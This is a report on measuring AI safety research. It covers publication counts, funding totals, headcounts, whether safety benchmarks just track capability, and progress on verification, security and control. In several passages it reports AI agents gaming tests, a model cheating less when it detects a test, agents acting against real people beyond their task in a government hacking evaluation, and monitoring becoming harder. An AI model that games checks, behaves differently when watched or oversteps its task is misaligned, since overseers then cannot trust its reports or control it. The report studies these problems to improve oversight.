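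The ratio of American to Chinese articles is a more reliable comparison, provided that the database is missing addresses equally often for both countries. It fell from 3.3 in the first edition to 2.5 in the second and 1.7 in the third. The American lead over China seems to be shrinking, but the table is poor evidence that the American share of the world's safety research has halved. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

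A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers for China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the research organisation Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. ETO's 6,772 Chinese articles average 94 a month over 2019–2024, even though there was presumably less of this research then. Comparing two months is a weak basis for a trend, because papers tend to cluster around conference deadlines.

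### Safety at the main conferences

Another group used a language model to classify every paper that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 onwards. The model used titles and abstracts to sort 55,794 papers into four classes: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class, which covers mainly misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced systems, contains 2,328 papers (4.2%), most of them recent. *Whose Safety?* used a similar method on ten conferences, including some on language technology and on ethics.

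| Year | Papers at the three conferences | Safety papers | Share | Share at the ten conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | Not covered |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | Not covered |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the conferences themselves grew too:

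growth in safety papers = growth in conference size × growth in safety's share

111 ≈ 4.4 × 25

The share is the better measure of attention to the subject, and most of the change in it came after 2023. Safety also overtook ethics at the ten conferences in 2025, with 1,282 papers against 1,213.

The two sets of percentages agree closely, but both groups used language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and defined safety in much the same way, so they may have made the same mistakes. *Whose Safety?* describes a check with a different model, Gemma, which agreed with the DeepSeek model 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. The two models agreed only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was one of the paper's main aims, and they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, since most papers passed this test. Without the main-aim test, the study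 would have counted 3,172 safety papers instead of 2,182.

Counting conference papers also leaves out much of the field's output, because safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts. The three conferences accepted only nine papers on AI control in eight years, and a funder who relied on that count could underestimate how many people work on it.

The group that classified the three conferences' papers also searched the full texts for signs of support from a list of safety organisations and funders. It found such links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 available papers from 2026. The search misses perhaps a tenth of the links, far too few to explain the drop in share. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the organisations that built the field. Some have presumably taken up new problems, while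 others may be relabelling what they already did, and a classifier that uses only abstracts can't easily distinguish the two.

### Why 2% and 8.3% can both be right

ETO's 2% and the 8.3% from the three conferences are based on different definitions, publications and dates. For example, ETO's definition includes a paper on keeping a tumour detector accurate after a hospital buys a new scanner, because the paper is about an AI system handling real conditions. The conference classification would probably put the same paper under reliability.

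ETO's broader definition should produce a higher percentage, and for similar years it does. Between 2019 and 2022, the three conferences accepted 114 safety papers out of 16,042, or 0.7%, compared with ETO's 2% for 2017–2022. The conferences' 2026 figure is higher than ETO's only because it comes after several years of rapid growth.

The percentage also depends on which publications are counted. If 30,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's database contains about 1.5 million AI articles for those six years, including a great many that apply AI to medicine, farming or engineering. The three conferences publish a tiny and unusual part of this research, by people who build the methods others use. ETO's newest total averages more than 9,000 safety articles a year, over nine times the 999 conference papers that make up 8.3%. Someone who wanted to make the field look big could cite either the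 conferences' higher percentage or ETO's higher number of papers.

Another count relies on vocabulary. The compiler of a dataset on the field's history searched preprints for phrases typical of AI safety, counting each paper once, and found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. This method is quick to repeat but especially sensitive to fashions in wording. If researchers start to write "alignment" instead of "fine-tuning", the count rises even if the research hasn't changed.

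### What three companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) applies a similar method to companies. Its author collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's online index. A language model estimated the probability that each was about safety from its title alone. The author rounded each probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to show how the share changed over time. Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic.

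The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023. The numbers don't fully support this, because safety's share of posts can fall even when a company publishes more safety research. If a company publishes 10 posts on safety and 5 on other subjects one year, then 12 on safety and 18 on other subjects the next, safety's share falls from 67% to 40%. The author acknowledges that Anthropic may have had more to announce about products such as its coding tool.

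Comparisons between the companies are even weaker, as the author also acknowledges. A blog post on a company's front page is partly publicity, whereas a research index includes papers that few people will read. The count treats a two-year project and a weekend's experiment as equal and leaves out everything a company keeps private, so it is only loosely related to how companies divide their researchers' time or computing power.

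### How much private funders give

A bulletin from the summer of 2026, written mainly for people looking for grants, lists 11 private funders of AI safety work. Its compiler estimated what each gave in 2025 and would give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | The funder later gave a similar forecast |
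| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Twice the amount for January to June |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of the fund's planned range |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess based on $130 million so far |
| Six others | About $30 million | At least $50 million | Various |

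The totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both include some double counting, because funders give to one another. If Coefficient Giving pays $1 million to an organisation that passes it on to researchers, the same money can appear in two rows. The compiler thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture. One of the smaller entries for 2025 is a third of the $30 million that a fund had raised over three years, because the fund hadn't reported how much it had given away.

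The largest entry, $400 million, is also uncertain. It is the sum of the grants that Coefficient Giving lists publicly under two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $351 million for 2025, which covers technical safety, security and building up the field. Both figures could be correct, since they differ in scope.

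Estimates for 2024 differ much more. Coefficient Giving now says it committed $168 million to the same three kinds of work that year. Its earlier figure was about $50 million, and someone who added up the technical safety grants in its database got about $28 million. Under its current definition, its giving roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. Comparing the lowest figure for 2024 with the bulletin's figure for 2025 would give fourteenfold growth, nearly all of it due to the change in definition.

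Commitments also differ from spending. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. A count of commitments puts the whole sum in 2026, though Epoch AI will spend only about $23 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025, so its grantees' spending will probably rise more gradually than its commitments.

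The bulletin leaves out government spending and the money AI companies spend on their own safety staff. An estimate from a few years ago put company spending at $32 million a year. Its author guessed the size of four companies' safety teams, multiplied by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover other costs. The estimate included little of the computing power that large experiments need. The same author's estimates for universities ran from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending mainly on whether they included academics with no ties to effective altruism, so a total for the whole field would mostly reflect who was counted.

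Forecasts of future funding are even less certain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. That total would cover every cause, and AI safety might get very little of it. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asked a few people how likely AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. If AI companies did lose that much value, funding from all the main donors could collapse at once, although another person suggested that this might also matter less if AI progress had stalled.

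### One year's $550 million and a history's $764 million

The dataset on the field's history contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, the publication of an important paper or the award of a grant. Its compiler found sources for 79 separate entries for grants and programmes, worth $764 million in total. At first sight, this means that 2025 accounted for most of the money anyone has ever given. A comparison of individual funders shows a different reason:

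| Funder | Dataset, whole history | Bulletin, 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $177 million | $400 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million | $35 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $9 million | $60 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $10 million |
| Manifund | $5.4 million | $6 million |
| Governments | $339 million | Not covered |

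The dataset is missing most of the grants. The bulletin reports 226 from Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone, nearly three times the number of entries in the dataset for all funders and years. Where the compiler used a funder's own annual totals, as for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the two sources' 2025 figures are almost identical. The compiler also gives separate annual totals for Open Philanthropy, which sum to $304 million up to 2024, but warns readers not to add them to the grants because that would count many of the same dollars twice.

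Governments account for 44% of the dataset's total, but some of that money may not have gone to research. Britain's entry of $159 million is mostly the £100 million the government announced for an AI taskforce in 2023, which was a budget for a public body much of whose work is testing. Announced money also doesn't always arrive. The FTX Future Fund began with a pledge of about $160 million, but the compiler could trace only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants made before the fund collapsed.

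These gaps undermine one of the compiler's main conclusions, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset contains about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, but Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 alone add up to $519 million. Governments have become important funders, but they look dominant in the dataset because a national programme is easier to find than hundreds of private grants.

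### How many people work on safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on related policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

The 2025 count covers organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, with the number of people working on safety at each estimated from its website. The technical list has 70 entries, with an estimated 50 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The number of technical staff fits growth of 21% a year. A model based on the 2022 data had predicted 484 people for 2025, 22% below the new count of 620.

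Some errors are easy to find. The technical list includes Apart Research, which organises research projects, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and the total includes both. The non-technical list credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

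The omissions probably matter more. Another commenter pointed out that the estimate measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. It misses a professor who studies how to make language models honest in a department without "safety" in its name, and it includes few Chinese institutes. The conference papers support this criticism, since five in six of the 2026 safety papers had no detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder.

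The fivefold growth in non-technical work also looks too large. According to the list, organisations that already existed in 2022 employed 294 of the 489 people. Some of these organisations have hired since then, but the 2022 estimate of 100 probably missed many people who already worked there. The growth in technical staff is more believable, because the two estimates of technical staff used more similar lists.

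Dividing the bulletin's $550 million by these 1,100 people gives a meaningless $500,000 per person, because the total excludes money from governments and companies while the headcount includes their staff. Some of the money also pays for computing, training courses and researchers the headcount missed. Both numbers also miss growth since 2025. Coefficient Giving has nearly tripled its planned commitments in a year and reports having more promising projects than people to work on them.

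### Whether money and papers rise together

The compiler of the historical dataset also compared money with papers, topic by topic, and concluded that the two rarely rise together. For each topic, the compiler worked out how many papers its grants would have produced at the field's average rate, and compared this with the actual number:

gap = papers on the topic ÷ (average papers per dollar × dollars granted to the topic)

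A gap above 1 means a topic has more papers than its funding would predict. Interpretability had by far the largest gap, at 36.9. Its preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset contains only $1.04 million in grants for it. Governance had relatively few papers for its funding, which rose from $0.4 million a year in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

The result for interpretability depends on funding missing from the data. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $2.6 million to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, for interpretability research. Adding this grant lowers the gap from 36.9 to about 10. The compiler also excluded investments, including $50 million for Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Including both sums lowers the gap to about 0.7, and interpretability goes from having the most papers per dollar of any topic to having slightly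 fewer than average. The data also omit what companies such as Anthropic spend on interpretability research from their own budgets.

Preprint counts are also a poor measure of some topics. Governance researchers often write reports for officials instead of academic papers, so their funding will seem to produce little. Funding for reinforcement learning from human feedback will seem to produce a lot. The number of preprints on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because it had become a standard way to build chatbots, and most of the researchers using it didn't need a safety grant.

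Even with complete data, comparing funding with papers year by year would miss much of the effect of grants. Suppose a university group receives $3 million in 2023 for a three-year project. It hires two students in 2024 and publishes most of its papers in 2025 and 2026. The grant paid for all the papers, but most of them appear two or three years after the year in which the money is counted.

A close match between funding and paper counts would not show that money produces papers. Funders may follow researchers to a topic that already looks promising. Another event can also increase both. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably did so by making language models interesting to donors and easy for researchers to study.

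A mismatch between money and papers is just as hard to interpret, especially when funders look for neglected problems. Suppose one topic has 500 papers and gets no grants, while another has 10 papers, gets $10 million and grows to 50 papers. The funded topic still has far fewer papers, yet the grants may have increased research on it fivefold. The compiler accepts that explanations of such mismatches are interpretations and open to dispute.

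Acknowledgements link funding to papers more directly, because researchers usually name whoever paid for their work. Open Philanthropy appears in 120 of the safety papers from the three conferences, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Acknowledgements are good evidence of which papers the money supported, but some of those researchers would have written much the same paper with another funder's money.

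## Measuring whether the problems are being solved (2021–2026)

A funder who wants to know whether defences against jailbreaks work needs an expert's judgement of the research or a test of the AI systems themselves. Counting papers on those defences isn't enough. Both kinds of evidence exist, but they are harder to interpret than they seem.

### A yearly map of the field

A small team has published a "Shallow review of technical AI safety" every year since 2023. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts papers and posts into about 70 research agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, the team gathered about 3,300 candidate links by searching for phrases such as "AI alignment" and by going through the publications of about 120 researchers and several discussion sites. Language models filtered and roughly sorted the links, and the team then reviewed the remaining ones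 by hand.

The finished review has about 800 links, up from 300 in 2024. The reviewers estimate that the field grows around 20% a year, which would account for only 60 of the 500 additional links. The rest are presumably there because the reviewers searched more thoroughly, as they acknowledge they did.

The main division in 2025 is between "black-box" methods, which deal with a model's behaviour, and "white-box" methods, which look inside it. In 2024 it was between controlling AI systems and understanding them. The reviewers also split and merged many agendas, which keeps the map useful for newcomers but makes it hard to compare one year with the next.

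The reviewers also guessed which problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) uses 13 problems from a list that a researcher known as davidad wrote in 2023. Seven of them show the range:

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
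| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| An agent has reasons to resist shutdown or changes | 6 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Plans that would solve alignment may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

An agenda can count towards several problems. There are 128 links between agendas and the 13 problems, and 79 of them (62%) are to the top three problems.

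These numbers measure how many agendas address each problem. The condition "if it succeeded" leaves out how likely success is, so all 29 agendas on the first problem could fail while one of the six on shutdown succeeds. The zero is more informative because a problem that nobody is working on is unlikely to be solved, although the reviewers may have missed someone.

The review also has a "Graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive, and separately lists organisations that are active but published nothing that year. Few fields keep such a record, and it can save a newcomer from joining a project that has already ended. But a funder deciding whether to revive an agenda needs to know whether it ended because the idea failed, the money ran out or its only researcher took another job.

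The reviewers acknowledge that they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent about two hours on each entry. They used only public information, left out misuse and policy, and think they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", or work that fits into a paper. They found few technical criticisms of the agendas and suspect they missed many. One researcher complained that the review listed three of his organisation's publications under nonexistent titles, probably invented by a language model. The review is useful for finding out what people are trying, but not for judging which attempts are working.

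### Whether safety is outpacing capability

Even a real improvement in safety may not be a result of safety research. Larger models make fewer factual mistakes, for example, whether or not anyone works on honesty. Supporters of differential technological development want people to advance protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, rather than simply advancing everything. For AI, that means research that makes systems safer than they would have become anyway:

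differential gain = observed gain in safety − gain expected from greater capability

Suppose a new model scores 72% on a safety test and its predecessor scored 60%. If other models as capable as the new one typically score 70%, the differential gain is 2 points, and the developer would mislead people by advertising a gain of 12.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how many safety tests have this problem. They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that captured the most variation between models:

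capability score of model i = (B × PC₁)ᵢ

B is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights. This single number captured about 71% of the variation. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models, if first and second are swapped in the safety ranking, as are fourth and fifth, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones about 0% and opposite ones −100%. Ren and colleagues classed correlations below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

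| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
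| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could raise these scores by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and suggest that researchers also relabel their work this way to win grants. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so it was a better research target than common misconceptions, which were already declining.

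Sometimes the choice of formula decides the matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score also rewards being right. For a model that always states the same confidence, it works out as:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

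The Brier score, for which lower is better, can be split into calibration error and a second term that here depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time but always assigns 100% confidence to its answers scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The overconfident model gets the better score, even though the comparison is supposed to test how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

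### Objections to the test

An improvement can be valuable even when the correlation is high. If a chatbot stops recommending wrong drug doses because it has learned more medicine, fewer people come to harm. Ren and colleagues would answer that researchers should then work on something else, since the dose problem will go away without them. That is a reasonable way to allocate research if the correlation holds in future models.

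Capable models may also score well because the companies that can afford the largest models can afford the most safety training. Ren and colleagues report results for base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Among these, TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability, so safety training can explain only part of the pattern.

According to the paper, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. Strongly negative correlations also need careful interpretation, because a model too weak to know any biology gets an excellent score on the weapons test. That test is therefore useful mainly for comparing models of similar ability.

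The paper's least convincing conclusion is that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Its alignment benchmarks measure whether people like a chatbot's answers, while the theorists worry about what a far more capable system would do if nobody could stop it. Ren and colleagues concede that current benchmarks miss such cases. This gap is a good reason to distrust the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the theorists chose the wrong problem.

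### What later studies found

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety tests differ from capability tests. Others have since asked whether safety tests agree with one another, as they should if they measure the same thing.

Benchmarks that claim to measure the same kind of safety often rank models quite differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues found this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), after running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from "Safetywashing" and found that many of the benchmarks unrelated to capability were also unrelated to each other, apart from three jailbreak tests that agreed closely.

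BBQ, a widely used test of bias, shows how slowly practice changes. Some of its questions can be answered from the text provided. In 2024, Ren and colleagues warned that scores on these questions mostly reflected capability, though Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result. In 2026, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy had more in common with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. BBQ was still often the only measure of bias that companies reported when releasing a model.

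Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked four benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and decide whether each is unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches everything, so its score depends only on π, the share of records that really are unsafe:

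F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 52.7%, which gives a score of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two safety scores in their first seven models. Models that were better at recognising harmless records were more willing to carry out harmful tasks, and the correlation between the scores was −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many claims about AI safety are based on comparisons of about seven models.

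*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reached a more optimistic result. It measured 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that models that did well on one usually did well on the others, as if each had a general level of alignment. The difference may arise because this study tested every behaviour within one framework. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. The apparent general level of alignment could therefore partly reflect how well models handle one style of test. Until someone measures the same behaviours with several styles of test, funders shouldn't treat any single score as the level of safety.

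### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since 2024. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators. Ten of these concern information sharing and nine concern current harms. The others cover risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and existential safety, meaning how a company plans to keep control of much more capable systems. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, using weights they chose themselves, and the institute averaged the grades. One of the experts was Stuart Russell, who helped write the 2015 priorities.

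Anthropic received the Future of Life Institute's highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+ and six companies failed, according to the institute's two-page summary.

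The Index grades companies on what they do, so a grade can change without any change in what research has made possible. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous, but no safety method stopped working as a result. A company could also improve its grade by publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, as the institute recommends to several of them, without anyone learning how to make AI safer. A company that used every known method perfectly might still deserve a poor grade for existential safety, because the necessary methods may not exist.

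The same caution applies to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which found that infrastructure for responsible AI was growing, though unevenly and more slowly than AI use. It describes growth in benchmarks, company policies and government institutes, which are mostly outputs.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so its choice of indicators and reviewers may lean towards harsh grades. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the seven experts agreed. OpenAI has the opposite interest, but it also said the industry hadn't solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026).

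### The 2015 questions, eleven years later

The 2015 document includes four computer science questions, on verification, validity, security and control, but no tests of progress on them. Any check therefore has to rely on evidence that people collected for other purposes.

**Verification** means checking whether a system meets its formal requirements. By 2015 a few researchers had tried to verify neural networks, and *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) judged that "much remains to be done". Researchers have since proved limited properties of small networks, for instance that tiny changes to an image won't change the label a network gives it. They still can't verify the systems people actually use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for Britain's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that developers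 can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

Much of the effort has gone into testing instead. The 2025 Shallow review lists 57 publications in which researchers attack models to see what goes wrong, and five on AI with guaranteed safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* even puts attacks on groups of agents in its section on verification. Tests are useful, but they offer a much weaker assurance than a proof. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that:

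failure rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)

Even if the tests resemble real use, a system that passes all 10,000 of them could still fail 300 times in a million uses. Nobody seems to publish how much of a deployed AI system's behavior is covered by any proof, which would be a natural measure of progress on the question as the 2015 document posed it.

**Validity** concerns whether the designers specified the right thing. A coding agent that makes its program pass a test without doing the task is the modern equivalent of the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. There has been some progress. AI agents working as researchers found training methods that nearly eliminated one kind of cheating in small models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark that offers models shortcuts, compared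 with about 30% for the next best model.

The same post gives a reason to doubt that result. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions mentioned a test, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws. It may therefore have become better at noticing artificial temptations rather than much more honest. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

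The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes cheating in the British government's tests, including a model that tried so persistently to cheat on an impossible task that it set off a security alert. The institute treats its counts as a minimum because its detector may miss cases. Nobody measures across the industry how often AI systems follow the letter of a request but defeat its purpose in everyday work.

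**Security** has the clearest evidence of progress. A British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works in general, rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Greater capability probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks.

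However, every system the institute tested was still vulnerable. The time it takes to find a jailbreak also matters less once people share it. If one person spends ten hours finding a jailbreak and 10,000 others copy it, the average time spent finding it is about 3.6 seconds per person. A better measure of success would be how often attackers get seriously harmful help, but there is no public figure for that.

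The 2015 document left open whether AI would make computer security easier or harder in the long run, though it leaned towards easier. The question is still unsettled. According to the Singapore Consensus, new AI models have raised the number of flaws people find in some critical software by over 1,000%. This improves security if the software's owners find the flaws first and repair them quickly, but makes it much worse if they don't.

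**Control** means that people can correct a system that turns out to be wrong. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, beyond anything their task called for. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that it could resume most of its work by October. Control succeeded in one sense, because people noticed the problem, stopped and made changes, but they did so only after the agents had acted. A more capable system might leave less time to respond.

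Monitoring is supposed to catch such behaviour earlier, often by having one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026 the institute described how monitoring might become harder. When Taylor and colleagues checked in December, they found that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This is the best evidence on any of the four questions, because the institute had published its expectations before it looked. Nobody can yet measure the harder, long-term part of the question, which is whether a system far more capable than today's would let people switch it off.

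### When models recognise the test

Models now often detect that they are being tested, which makes all evidence from tests harder to use. This is one of the difficulties behind the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in 5% of those it does. If it recognises one test in five, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises four tests in five, the measured rate falls to 10%, which would look like a large improvement even though only the model's ability to recognise tests had changed.

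The effect can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its score substantially, and giving it a false purpose worsened it substantially. The models seem to have done badly partly because they guessed wrong about what the testers wanted.

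This appears to contradict the result for Fable 5.2, which cheated less when told about a test. But the two results involve different tasks, and the sentence peralice added also hinted at what the test measured, so both results could come from models adjusting to a test's apparent purpose. In either case the score depends partly on how the model interprets the situation, and a funder can't assume the error always goes in the same direction.

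OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use. This is probably the most promising remedy, because it compares test results with the real-world behavior they are meant to predict. For now, it depends on a company studying its own products with data that outsiders can't see.

### What a trackable priority needs

Checking whether a priority is being met requires a baseline, a measure, a date for measuring and someone to do it. The measure has to be fixed in advance, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick one that improved. Few funders or companies are as strict with themselves as Wang and colleagues, who wrote down their rules before each stage of their study. They still called all their results exploratory, because nobody had independently recorded when they wrote the rules and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

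| | Baseline | Measure fixed in advance | Date | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 priorities | No | No | No | No |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | No | No | No | No |
| AI Safety Index | Earlier editions | Partly, since reviewers choose the weights | Regular editions, but no targets | Yes, though the publisher campaigns on the subject |
| British work on monitoring | Expectations from May 2026 | Partly | No target | Independent of the companies, but checking its own forecast |

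A trackable version of the 2015 question on security might read: "By December 2028, an outside team with a fixed budget should need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak for each of the five most widely used models, compared with several hours in 2025." In 2029, people could check whether this target had been met, even if they disagreed about whether 100 hours was enough.

Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the assessor should keep the test questions secret and replace them, while keeping the measure itself fixed. To keep results comparable, the assessor can run an old model on each new set of questions. If the old model scored 40% on the old questions and scores 30% on the new ones, a new model that scores 50% on the new questions has improved by 20 points, not 10. The assessor should also report how scores relate to capability, as Ren and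 colleagues recommend, so that readers can see how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

Some priorities can't yet meet these conditions. Nobody knows how to measure whether a future superintelligence would accept being switched off, and a funder who insisted on a number would end up with a convenient but irrelevant one. For such problems, the first target could be to develop a measure. Researchers would propose a test by a set date, and independent critics would try to build an unsafe system that passes it.
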